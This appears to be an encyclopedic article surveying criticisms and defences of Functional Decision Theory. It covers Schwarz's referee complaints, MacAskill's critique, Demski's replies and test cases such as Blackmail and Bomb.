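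Several supporters of FDT accepted many of his complaints. Readers of LessWrong discussed his report in January 2019 in the open thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One reader took the report to mean only that the paper's presentation and argument were not good enough for a top philosophy journal. A defender of FDT wrote that mainstream philosophers could hardly recognise the assumption behind causal decision theory as an assumption, but granted that the paper's explanation had evidently failed to get the point across. Another commenter thought it premature to blame philosophers' rigidity, since the defence relied on views about hypothetical versions of oneself that the paper neither stated nor argued for.

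Schwarz published six numbered complaints and left out others about particular passages and notation. One complaint disputes the claim that FDT agents do better than their rivals, a claim closely connected to how good the theory's advice is. The other five concern the paper's scholarship, wording and mathematics.

### Earlier work and the rival theories

The easiest complaint to fix was that the paper left out Fisher and Gauthier. Schwarz thought FDT closely resembled their theories and wanted the authors to explain how it differed. Buck Shlegeris, who was then at MIRI and found Schwarz's case against FDT unpersuasive, guessed in November 2019 that this complaint was "completely legitimate". A few pages of comparison would have answered it, though they might also have made FDT look less new.

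Schwarz was harsher about the paper's treatment of causal and evidential decision theory, calling its criticisms "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The paper tried to show that each theory sometimes gives clearly wrong advice, but its examples were well known and the theories' defenders already had answers to them. Against evidential decision theory, it used medical cases such as the smoking lesion. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such a case would have to be highly unusual to cause the theory any trouble. Schwarz knew of no case where he thought causal decision theory, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspected that Ahmed would say the same of evidential decision theory.

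Yudkowsky and Soares do acknowledge some of these answers in a footnote in the arXiv version. They say that two refinements of evidential decision theory allow the agent to smoke, and they promise other cases in which the refinements do not help. Schwarz may have read a different version or thought a footnote was not enough.

Schwarz also found outright mistakes. One was the claim that if an agent is already certain she will take both boxes, evidential decision theory tells her to take both. On his reconstruction, the reasoning was that one-boxing has probability 0, so its expected utility, an average weighted by probabilities conditional on one-boxing, is undefined. Two-boxing then wins by default because it has a definite value. Schwarz replied that many writers on probability, from Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek, have denied that conditional probabilities must be undefined in such cases. He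 also saw no reason to rank a number above an undefined quantity. In the arXiv version, Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result by adding to their formula for evidential decision theory the stipulation that the agent does not consider acts with probability 0.

The paper's other mistake was to claim that causal decision theorists also ask an agent to imagine something impossible, because she imagines her body acting differently while her decision function stays the same. "Who says that?" Schwarz asked. When a causal theorist considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he said, she imagines an agent who *decides* to take one box. The charge has some basis in Judea Pearl's version of the theory. If the causal graph includes the output of the agent's decision function, intervening on her act leaves that output unchanged. But a body that fails to carry out a decision is odd, not logically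 impossible. Schwarz doubted the charge was true even of Pearl's version, and he was sure it was false of the versions by David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, which the paper largely ignored.

This mistake mattered to the larger argument because FDT requires its followers to suppose impossible things, and that would count less against it if causal decision theory did the same.

### Two different suppositions

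Schwarz's first complaint was that the paper was inconsistent about what an FDT agent supposes. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, and in others what would happen if FDT gave a certain output. These questions can have different answers.

He illustrated the difference with the transparent boxes, in the case where the agent can see that the right-hand box is empty. If we ask in ordinary English what would happen if she took only that box, the natural answer is that she would get an empty box. The predictor has made mistakes before, and nothing she does now can put money into the box. If we ask instead what would happen if *FDT recommended* taking only that box, it is more plausible that she would find a million, because the predictor would have foreseen the recommendation. The paper often gave the second answer to the first question.

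Schwarz argued that this caused trouble whichever way Yudkowsky and Soares meant it. If they meant that an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, they were defining expected utility as many causal decision theorists do, including Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and Joyce. FDT would then be a special case of causal decision theory that makes unusual assumptions about what would happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to argue for those assumptions. They could not do so by pointing to how well FDT agents do in the long run, because that has no bearing on what an English sentence means. Schwarz allowed that if the predictor is very reliable, a listener can hear "if she took one box, she would get a million" as true, but the sentence is false on another, more obvious reading.

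Schwarz argued that FDT cannot always be understood as a theory about what would happen if the agent performed an act. His example was blackmail, where FDT tells the victim to refuse because a predictor would not have threatened someone who refuses. Refusing looks good here because FDT considers a situation in which nobody threatens her. But in that situation she has nothing to refuse, so it cannot be what would happen if she refused.

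The arXiv version still has both accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares give a general formula in which the agent weighs each outcome by its probability in a hypothetical scenario where she carries out the act. Elsewhere they say she should vary the output of her function and everything that depends on it.

Schwarz proposed that the authors drop every claim about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and say instead that she evaluates act A by supposing that FDT outputs A in her decision problem. The authors' preferred version of FDT, which evaluates whole policies, also avoids the problem of the missing refusal, because an agent can have a policy of refusing blackmail even if nobody ever blackmails her. Either change would have made the paper clearer, but would also have made it more obvious how much depends on the supposition about FDT's output. The paper gave no rule for reasoning from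 that supposition.

### Supposing that a piece of mathematics is false

Imagine an agent whose decision function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. To work out the value of two-boxing, she has to suppose that it outputs "two boxes", which is mathematically impossible. She can then reason as follows:

1. The function outputs "two boxes". (This is her supposition.)
2. Either the function outputs "two boxes" or box B contains $1,000,000. (This follows from line 1, because an either-or statement is true if one of its halves is.)
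3. The function does not output "two boxes". (This is a fact of mathematics.)
4. Therefore box B contains $1,000,000. (Line 3 rules out the first half of line 2.)

Each step is valid in standard logic. But she could have written "box B is empty" in line 2 and proved that instead, because everything follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call *explosion*. Schwarz added that she could equally prove that the box contains a round square. If the supposition works this way, she can't compare her options, because every payoff follows from it.

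Schwarz thought that the way mathematicians reason from false suppositions made things worse for FDT. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one. She multiplies all the primes together, adds 1, and shows that the result would be a prime larger than the largest prime. She accepts that this absurdity follows, so she rejects the supposition. An FDT agent instead has to keep her false supposition and draw a few sensible conclusions from it, such as that the predictor left the box empty, without drawing the absurd ones.

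Yudkowsky and Soares had a different mathematical practice in mind, in which mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she does not yet know what her function will output. But the mathematician gives up the supposition as soon as she finds a contradiction. And while she doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, she can judge only how likely various things are if it *turns out* to be false, whereas FDT requires a judgement about what *would* be so if the function's output were different.

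The difficulty also arises in terms of probability. Let s be the sentence "my function outputs 'two boxes'". Let M be the elementary arithmetic and the definition of the function, which together entail that s is false. An agent who is certain of M and has worked out what follows from it gives s a probability of 0. The usual way to suppose something is to calculate probabilities conditional on it. For any outcome o, this gives

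P(o | s) = P(o and s) / P(s) = 0 / 0

which has no value. Perhaps some other rule could give her a new set of probabilities, Q, to use while she supposes s. Then Q(s) = 1. Schwarz assumed that she would still be certain of elementary arithmetic, so that Q(M) = 1 as well, because an agent who is no longer sure whether 0 = 1 can't rely on any calculation. But M entails not-s, and one of the basic requirements on probabilities is that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that entails it. So Q(not-s) = 1 too. The probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1, and here they add up to 2. Q is therefore not a probability function in the ordinary sense, and the usual reasons for trusting an average calculated from it no longer apply.

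Schwarz also worried about how far the supposition reaches. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But FDT's output is not an event with a time and place, and he knew of no good account of how to suppose general claims of this kind, even when those claims could be true. An agent considering what would follow if FDT gave a different output in one problem needs to know whether she may assume that its outputs in all other problems stay the same. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of some other act in a different problem.

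Schwarz did not see why the paper used an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A* in this problem. This is possible, because there could be agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. The paper assumes that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed in everything she imagines. Schwarz guessed that there was a reason for this assumption, but the paper does not give one. One possible reason is the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, where the agent needs to suppose that her twin's choice changes along with her own. Supposing something about her own character does not obviously imply that her twin's choice would change too.

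### Joyce's representation theorem

Schwarz also criticized the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. Such a theorem assumes basic rules about preference, for instance that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Schwarz regarded representation theorems as an important part of the case for the standard theories, but the paper treated those theories as though they rested only on intuitions about cases.

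Joyce's theorem covers more than one decision theory because it leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. Evidential and causal theorists can each supply their own kind of supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares proposed to do the same for FDT.

But the theorem restricts the kind of supposition allowed, and Schwarz identified two conditions that FDT appears to violate. First, the resulting probabilities must be coherent, and the argument about M and s suggests that FDT's are not. Second, supposing an act must make it certain that the agent performs it. FDT fails this condition in the blackmail case, where supposing that FDT recommends refusing makes it likely that nobody threatens the agent and she never refuses anything.

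The authors could have dealt with this complaint by deleting the claim. Schwarz said he would have liked to see a representation theorem for FDT, but that a paper could do without one. Proving one would take new work. The policy version might satisfy the second condition, because an agent who supposes that she has a policy has it in every situation she then imagines. It would not help with the first, because the output of a fixed function is a mathematical fact even when that output is a policy.

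### Is the theory too vague to assess?

William MacAskill, who called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the missing rule leaves FDT's recommendations undetermined even in the cases meant to motivate it.

The referee tried to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false. He reasoned that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world without that truth would be completely unlike ours. Either all of mathematics would be different or, by explosion, every mathematical statement would be true. In both cases he pictured a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. If an FDT agent has to imagine a world like that whenever she considers an act she will not perform, she learns nothing about boxes or predictors from the comparison.

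Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an FDT agent does not need a general theory of false arithmetic. She needs to work out only how a predictor's forecast would change if FDT's output were different, and people seem to do this fairly well in everyday life. This is a fair reply to the picture of a world without atoms, since nobody imagines such a world when wondering what a friend expects of them. But it assumes that only the forecast would change, which a rule would have to establish.

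MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about which things in the world run the agent's function. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It might be calculating the negative of each sum, or it might be calculating the same sums as an ordinary calculator, with makers who use the minus sign to mean "positive". MacAskill thought that which of these it is doing depends entirely on how someone chooses to interpret the display, and that the same is true of a predictor's model of an agent. He added that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision function, and then she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

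One commenter replied that the two calculators have the same structure, which is all FDT needs. That helps with the minus signs but not with the economy, because the economy in MacAskill's example also has the same structure as the function. Abram Demski of MIRI agreed in his comments on the same post that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence. He was willing to rely on facts about which computations are running because he thought he needed them anyway to explain things like whether an organism is suffering.

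### Demski's defence

Demski conceded more about counterpossibles than Yudkowsky and Soares had. He called the problem of saying what counterpossibles mean a "grave difficulty" that would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it, but he thought none could.

Demski had argued that causal decision theory faces the same difficulty because physics can be written as mathematics. If the world is a mathematical structure, then to suppose that a physical event had gone differently is to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter objected that physicists can describe a system by its state and the rules for how the state changes, then ask what would happen if something suddenly altered the state, and get a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying that it would take more than "physics is math" to make the point. By the standard he set in his earlier concession,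 the difficulty counts heavily against FDT unless someone finds a better argument that causal decision theory shares it.

His argument about evidential decision theory has held up better. An agent that is a computer program may be able to prove from its own code what it will do. Every other act then has probability 0, so the program can't calculate what to expect if it performs one. Schwarz accused the paper of mishandling this situation. An evidential theorist could give his reply that some conditional probabilities make sense even when the condition has probability 0. But she would still have to say what those probabilities are when the condition is mathematically false.

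Demski also argued that causal decision theory is incomplete in much the same way, since it takes for granted a description of what causes what. He admitted that a method for learning causes might seem easier to find than one for learning logical dependence, but he was not sure that it is. He imagined a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might more easily learn that it controls the simulation's moves than that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. This example gives a reason to think that machines could learn logical dependence from experience. But Pearl's methods for learning causal structure already exist, and Demski did not claim that anyone had comparable methods for logical structure.

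Demski gave a fuller answer to the charge that FDT's probabilities are incoherent. He appealed to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical statements whose truth is not yet known. According to Demski, it keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. This removes a step from Schwarz's argument, because an agent can be certain of M and still give s some probability if she has not worked out that M rules s out. But Demski said that researchers had so far used logical induction only to define a kind of evidential conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems and not in others. This conditional describes what an agent should expect if she *learns* that her function outputs "two boxes". So logical induction may restore coherence, but it does not yet supply the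 supposition that separates FDT from evidential decision theory.

Demski's other example was modal UDT, a simplified model based on provability logic, the branch of logic that studies what a formal system can prove. The agent in this model is deterministic, so it will perform only one act. But it treats an act as possible or impossible according to what it can prove, which gives it a well-defined set of alternatives. The model is evidence that an agent can reason about its own output without concluding that everything is true. Demski found it somewhat awkward to call this an example of FDT, because it does not use the dependence graphs on which Yudkowsky and Soares based their theory.

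Demski also pointed out that some problems do not require counterpossibles. If a decision problem can be written as a one-player game, with every chance event and its probability specified in advance, updateless decision theory picks the plan whose expected payoff is highest as calculated at the start of the game. Demski thought this answered much of MacAskill's critique. He admitted that it does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic, and those include many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares most wanted to explain.

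Demski, like Bensinger, understood FDT as an umbrella term and thought some of its vagueness was deliberate. But the paper described FDT as a single, simple decision rule and compared it case by case with two established theories, so readers had reason to ask for the details.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, reacted similarly to this whole family of theories. In *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said that nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory as precisely and rigorously as philosophers had written up the causal and evidential theories. She was unsure whether the three were genuine competitors or intriguing ideas that might lead to a competitor.

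A journal might still have accepted the paper without a solution to the problem of counterpossibles. Schwarz complained that the authors said too little about the problem, but he did not make solving it a condition of publication, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper by Levinstein and Soares that admitted the same gap. The authors could have revised their paper to discuss Fisher and Gauthier, correct the account of the rival theories, settle on one supposition and drop the claim about Joyce's theorem. But without a rule for reasoning from that supposition, they could have defended FDT only in cases where readers already agree about what depends on the agent's decision.

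## What did philosophers find wrong with the theory's advice?

In some cases nearly everyone agrees about what FDT recommends, and critics say the recommendation is plainly bad. In their examples, an agent knows what situation she is in, and one act would clearly leave her better off from there. FDT tells her to do something else, because if her decision function had that other output, she would probably have been in a better situation to begin with. Schwarz published two such cases alongside the complaints he had made as a referee, and William MacAskill added a more extreme one in September 2019.

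### Blackmail and Procreation

In Schwarz's Blackmail, the agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer demands $1, once, to keep quiet. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and he threatens only people he expects to pay. The agent is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would not protect her in future. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse, because a blackmailer would probably have left her alone if her decision function output "refuse". Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because she has already been threatened and can't choose not to have been. He admits he can't prove the point from premises that a defender of FDT would accept.

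A commenter objected in October 2022 that FDT does not always refuse, because the right policy depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that exposure would cost the agent $100,000 and that the blackmailer misjudges a fraction e of the people he considers. An agent who would pay loses $1 if he judges her correctly. An agent who would refuse loses $100,000 if he misjudges her. Their expected losses are:

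Paying: (1 − e) × $1

Refusing: e × $100,000

Refusing leads to a smaller loss only if e is below about 1 in 100,000. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and that he had such a blackmailer in mind. The commenter's point therefore shows that FDT avoids absurd advice about ordinary blackmailers, but not about nearly infallible ones.

Other defenders questioned whether the agent can assume that she is really being threatened. On their view, she might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is imagining while he decides whether to make a threat, and her decision settles whether she is real. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thought he could see what these defenders meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

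The objection also applies when the stakes are small. In a case that Schwarz worked out with another commenter, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back. Fred is free to refuse. But Alice convinces him that before she paid, she worked out what he should do according to FDT, and that she would have paid only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares ending up with $11 by returning the $9 with ending up with $10 by refusing, so he hands back money he doesn't owe. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes.

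Schwarz's other case, Procreation, has no predictor. The agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that doing so would make her life miserable, but she would rather have a miserable life than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Say that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 70, and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Then an FDT agent calculates:

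Having no child: (1 − q) × 100

Having a child: 70

If q is above 0.3, she has the child and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father knows that she already exists, so she chooses having no child, which is worth 100, over having one, which is worth 70.

Defenders of FDT replied that the story is incoherent. If the father faced the same choice, he too existed only because his own father had chosen to have a child, and so on. If his existence did not depend on such a choice, he had different reasons, and his decision need not match his daughter's. Schwarz answered that in his story she only has *reason to believe* her father faced the same choice, and that causal and evidential decision theory can handle such a belief without paradox.

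A commenter made a better reply in January 2022, arguing that the two agents face different problems. The FDT agent's father shares her theory, while the causal agent benefits from a father who followed a theory she rejects. If the causal agent's father had followed causal decision theory, he would have had no children and she would not exist. So causal agents do better if both agents have the same father, but FDT agents do better if each agent's father shares her theory. The case can't show which theory is better until someone decides which comparison is right.

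### Bomb

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes following FDT as harmful as possible to the agent, who must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Taking the Left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box the agent would take. She put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and no bomb if she expected the agent to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict the agent's actions again.

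Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would have output it too, and there would be no bomb.

Let D be the loss, in dollars, that she attaches to burning to death. Before she has seen anything, the two policies have these expected costs:

Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Taking Right: $100, less a negligible amount

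Left is the better policy unless D, the harm of burning measured in dollars, is more than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If a trillion trillion agents had the policy of taking Left, about one of them would burn and each of the others would save $100. People accept a far greater risk of death when they cross a road to save a minute.

Once she has seen the bomb, the costs are:

Taking Left: D

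Taking Right: $100

Right is now better if D, the amount she would pay to avoid burning to death, is more than $100. If D is between $100 and $10²⁶, the best policy to have beforehand differs from the best act now. Both sides accept these calculations but disagree about which pair of costs the agent should use when she chooses.

MacAskill defends the later standpoint with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act, she should choose the act that gives her the most utility. He thinks any plausible theory must respect this, because without uncertainty a theory of expected utility has nothing to calculate. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything empirical, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his argument equally well. He considers FDT's advice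 in Bomb worse than anything causal or evidential decision theory recommends.

### Before or after the observation?

Demski defends the earlier standpoint, from which a policy is best if it has the highest expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. This standard is called *prior optimality*. He argues that by this standard an FDT agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and that the loss does not show the bet was foolish.

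But unlike the gambler, whose bet is over, the agent in Bomb can still save her own life by paying $100. Critics of FDT can agree that the policy was a good bet and still ask why she should go on following it.

Demski replies that anyone stating a decision problem should have some idea of how agents come to face it. MacAskill describes Bomb from the standpoint of someone who has already read the note, but he also gives the predictor's failure rate, which matters only to someone considering what else might have happened. He has to include it, because if the predictor never erred, an agent who was going to take Left could not find a bomb there. Demski concludes that the two sides mean different things by a decision problem. Causal and evidential theorists would see no difference between Bomb and a bare choice between dying and paying $100. For FDT the two are entirely different, because nobody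 has made a prediction in the bare choice.

MacAskill doubted that prior optimality was a sensible standard. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that she should choose avocado if judged by her earlier beliefs, which is absurd. Demski replied that the standard applies to policies, not single acts. If she was initially 80% confident that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado would give her the sandwich she likes better 80% of the time, while choosing whichever she turns out to like would do so every time, so the second policy is better even by her earlier beliefs. This reply succeeds because prior optimality allows an agent to learn from what she sees. It conflicts with acting on her current knowledge only in cases such as Bomb, where her policy affects which situations she is likely to face.

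MacAskill also pointed out that the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares does not mention this standard, although much of their argument depends on it.

Other commenters attacked Guaranteed Payoffs directly. Once Parfit's hitchhiker is safe in the city, she knows exactly what paying $1,000 will bring her, so under the principle she should keep the money. A member of MIRI's staff who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave another example. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If the agent wins, the predictor will pay her $2, but only if the predictor expects that she would have handed over $1 after losing. An agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would not pay after losing, so the predictor doesn't pay her when she wins, and she can expect nothing. These examples show that following the principle can leave an agent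 worse off, but they do not refute it, because MacAskill can say that the hitchhiker and the gambler would be better off as people who pay, but have no reason to pay once the time comes.

One defence of FDT in Bomb relies on how rarely its followers burn. In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who argued that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, described a case in which most of them pay the price. Everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. If a life is worth 100 and losing the leg costs 30, the policies have these values:

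Cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (100 − 30) = 69.93

Keeping the leg: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

FDT recommends the leg injury, and nearly every FDT agent who wakes will have to carry it out, so a defender can't dismiss it as rare bad luck. She can reply that the agent gets a waking life in return, just as the hitchhiker gets a rescue for her $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay once she reaches the city needs a reason to treat the injury differently, and the fact that it is worse than losing $1,000 is not enough.

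### Selfishness and commitment

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thought that one version of the Bomb argument works against applying his theory to people. He pointed out that the story does not say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left. If the real agent then finds a bomb, the predictor must have erred, and updateless decision theory agrees that she should take Right. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, then an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Dai imagined her caring only about what happens to *her*. If she is the simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice does not matter to her. If she is real, Left will kill her, so in neither case does she have a reason to take Left.

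Updateless decision theory can't give her this advice. It requires preferences about how the whole history of the world goes that don't single out any person in it as "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about her copies as much as about herself. Dai thought that people plausibly do have the selfish preferences it leaves out. He didn't see this as a problem for AI systems, because he saw no sense in building one with such preferences. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that if she had not bound herself, she could reasonably take Right, and he was not sure how to answer her.

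This is a considerable concession, since Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as a theory for people as well as machines. Its effect on the original example is less certain. It applies if the agent might be a simulation, but a predictor could perhaps forecast her choice without creating anything that has experiences or interests. A commenter raised this possibility and noted that a sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might have to be conscious too.

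*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, an essay from July 2026, removes the ambiguity. In its version, Bomb*, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do if she sees a bomb in Left, without needing to simulate her. Instead of costing $100, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left, so repairing the story does not remove the counterexample.

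The essay then defends the act without calling it rational. Nearly everyone agrees that if a person can make herself unable to pay a blackmailer before he decides whether to threaten her, she should. The essay proposes a general commitment of this kind, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps that commitment refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver and takes the Left box, as an FDT agent would. This gives critics most of what they argued for, because the agent in front of the bomb now acts out of loyalty to her earlier self and not because burning is the rational choice. It also leaves a gap, because a causal agent has reason to make the commitment before the predictor acts, but making it afterwards can't change the prediction. The essay's author doesn't consider commitment a complete answer, and thinks the LessWrong view it was meant to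 replace is closer to the truth.

### Predictors who know only the agent's nationality

MacAskill argued that FDT also fails in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the case it was supposed to get right. The predictor need not simulate the agent. She might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent has chosen in the past, or have painted the $1,000 box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. She need not be very accurate either, since with the usual prizes an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the prediction does not come from anything like the agent's decision function, FDT treats the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thought the appeal of one-boxing had never depended on how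 the predictor makes her forecast.

Demski had some sympathy with this objection. He thought FDT took both boxes more often than its supporters would like, and said simplified formal versions of such theories have shown the same fault. He hoped a better account of logical dependence would correct it. But he doubted that an agent should take one box when the prediction is as crude as in MacAskill's examples. He also thought nationality could be relevant. Suppose a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, and the agent is one of them. If she imagines her reasoning leading to a different choice, she may have to imagine theirs changing too. That would alter the statistics the predictor relies on, though perhaps not by enough to change the forecast.

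FDT's defenders have the better case on nationality. An English agent can't make herself Scottish by leaving $1,000 behind. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and no English person, an English one-boxer gets nothing. FDT's advice here also follows from the rule that Soares and Levinstein applied to eye colour, so it wasn't invented to meet the objection.

The theory is harder to apply when a predictor relies on the agent's past choices. She runs no model of the agent, but the agent's decision function produced the record she consults. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula does not settle whether her prediction therefore depends on the function's current output. People usually predict one another this way, so the theory is unclear about the kind of prediction its users will meet most often.

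### Sudden changes in the advice

MacAskill's next objection starts with a physical process, such as a brain lesion, that makes an agent likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, another person examines the lesion, works out what the agent will do, and puts the money in the box herself. MacAskill presumed that FDT would now recommend taking one box, because someone is predicting the agent. A long series of cases connects these two, with the person understanding less and less of what she is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice, which he found very implausible.

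Demski, a MIRI staff member, replied that every theory of expected utility has points where a small change in the world reverses which act is better. This can happen, for example, when one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1. He compared it to a traveller who switches from one hotel to another when the price changes by a penny.

Whether these replies succeed depends on whether dependence comes in degrees. Let q be the probability, in the agent's eyes, that the prediction depends on her function. If it does, and the predictor is accurate, taking one box gains her $999,000. If it does not, taking one box costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box is therefore

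q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The advice changes at q = 0.001, where the two acts are worth the same, so the change makes almost no difference to the payoff. The hotel example works the same way. But if a process either computes the agent's function or does not, and the agent knows every physical detail, then q jumps from 0 to 1 at some point in the series, and the gain jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. MacAskill found this kind of jump implausible, and comparisons with hotel prices do not explain it. To avoid it, FDT needs a graded measure of dependence, which nobody has supplied.

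### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

MacAskill argued that no fact settles which algorithm the foreign calculator with the reversed minus signs is running. If he is right, FDT's advice is unsettled even when the predictor simulates the agent perfectly. On one interpretation of the simulation's outputs, it runs her algorithm and she should take one box, but on another it runs a different algorithm and she should take both.

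The commenter who had replied that the two calculators share a structure applied the point to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the simulation works in French and outputs "une boîte" when the agent outputs "one box". The agent can still compare both choosing one box with both choosing two. The language doesn't affect how the predictor fills the boxes, so the agent need only consider whether one output can be worked out from the other.

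The answer also suggests a reply to MacAskill's worry about an economy that happens to have the same structure as the agent's decision function. FDT could count only those matches that an agent has evidence for and could use in choosing. She has no evidence that her reasoning mirrors the economy, so she can ignore the possibility. But this makes FDT more modest. Two agents in the same situation might have to act differently because only one had noticed a match, and the rule still leaves open what would change if a matching process had a different output.

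Demski replied more generally that judgements about logical dependence might be subjective in the same way that probabilities are for a Bayesian. A Bayesian treats probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief, and so already accepts that no fact outside the agent fixes the right ones for a problem. Demski conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. The comparison is also incomplete, because probability theory gives a Bayesian rules for keeping her beliefs consistent and for revising them, and FDT has no comparable rules for judgements of dependence.

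The harder question, which Soares and Levinstein had raised, is how much the output of a similar but different algorithm would change if the agent's did. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog used a variant of the smoking lesion to argue against the obvious proposal, which is to use what the agent would expect the other algorithm to do if she learned her own output. In his variant, a program checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if she does, the program damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If she learned that her own function outputs "abstain", she would expect the program to have found no lesion. Under the proposal, she should therefore abstain, which is the evidential theorist's advice that FDT was designed to avoid.

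His example rules out the simplest way of extending FDT from exact copies to the approximate copies that human predictors would use. But he went too far in concluding that FDT gives no advice in any realistic case, because its advice is clear enough when two copies of one program play against each other.

### Do FDT agents get more utility?

MacAskill agreed with the spirit of judging theories by how well their followers do, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but he found that their paper measures success in several different ways:

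- how much utility agents who follow FDT obtain, apparently over their lives;
- how much an agent would get on average if she faced a particular dilemma repeatedly;
- how much she gets "in expectation", with no indication of when someone should calculate it;
- how much a theory's followers tend to achieve in practice;
- how well a theory does across all "fair" problems;
- how well an agent does in possible worlds other than the one she is in.

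Which theory does better can depend on which of these measures is used. The table compares FDT with causal decision theory in two problems, using the figures already given and assuming that the predictor errs as rarely as stated in each problem. For each problem, it shows results first averaged over everyone who enters, then only for agents who have made a particular observation.

| Who is compared | FDT agent | CDT agent |
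|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: everyone who enters | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Transparent boxes: those who see both full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Bomb: everyone who enters | loses 10⁻²⁴ × D | loses about $100 |
| Bomb: those who see the bomb | loses D | loses $100 |

Schwarz had made the same point about Blackmail. FDT agents do better when the comparison includes how rarely blackmailers threaten them, but causal agents do better among people who have already been threatened.

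Yudkowsky and Soares had also argued that a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answered that this depends on the world the daughter lives in. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, any other theory would be better for her. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed evidential decision theory. A commenter rightly objected to the second example, since no theory she adopts later can change whether she has the gene. The stake example is sound, but Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded cases like it as unfair.

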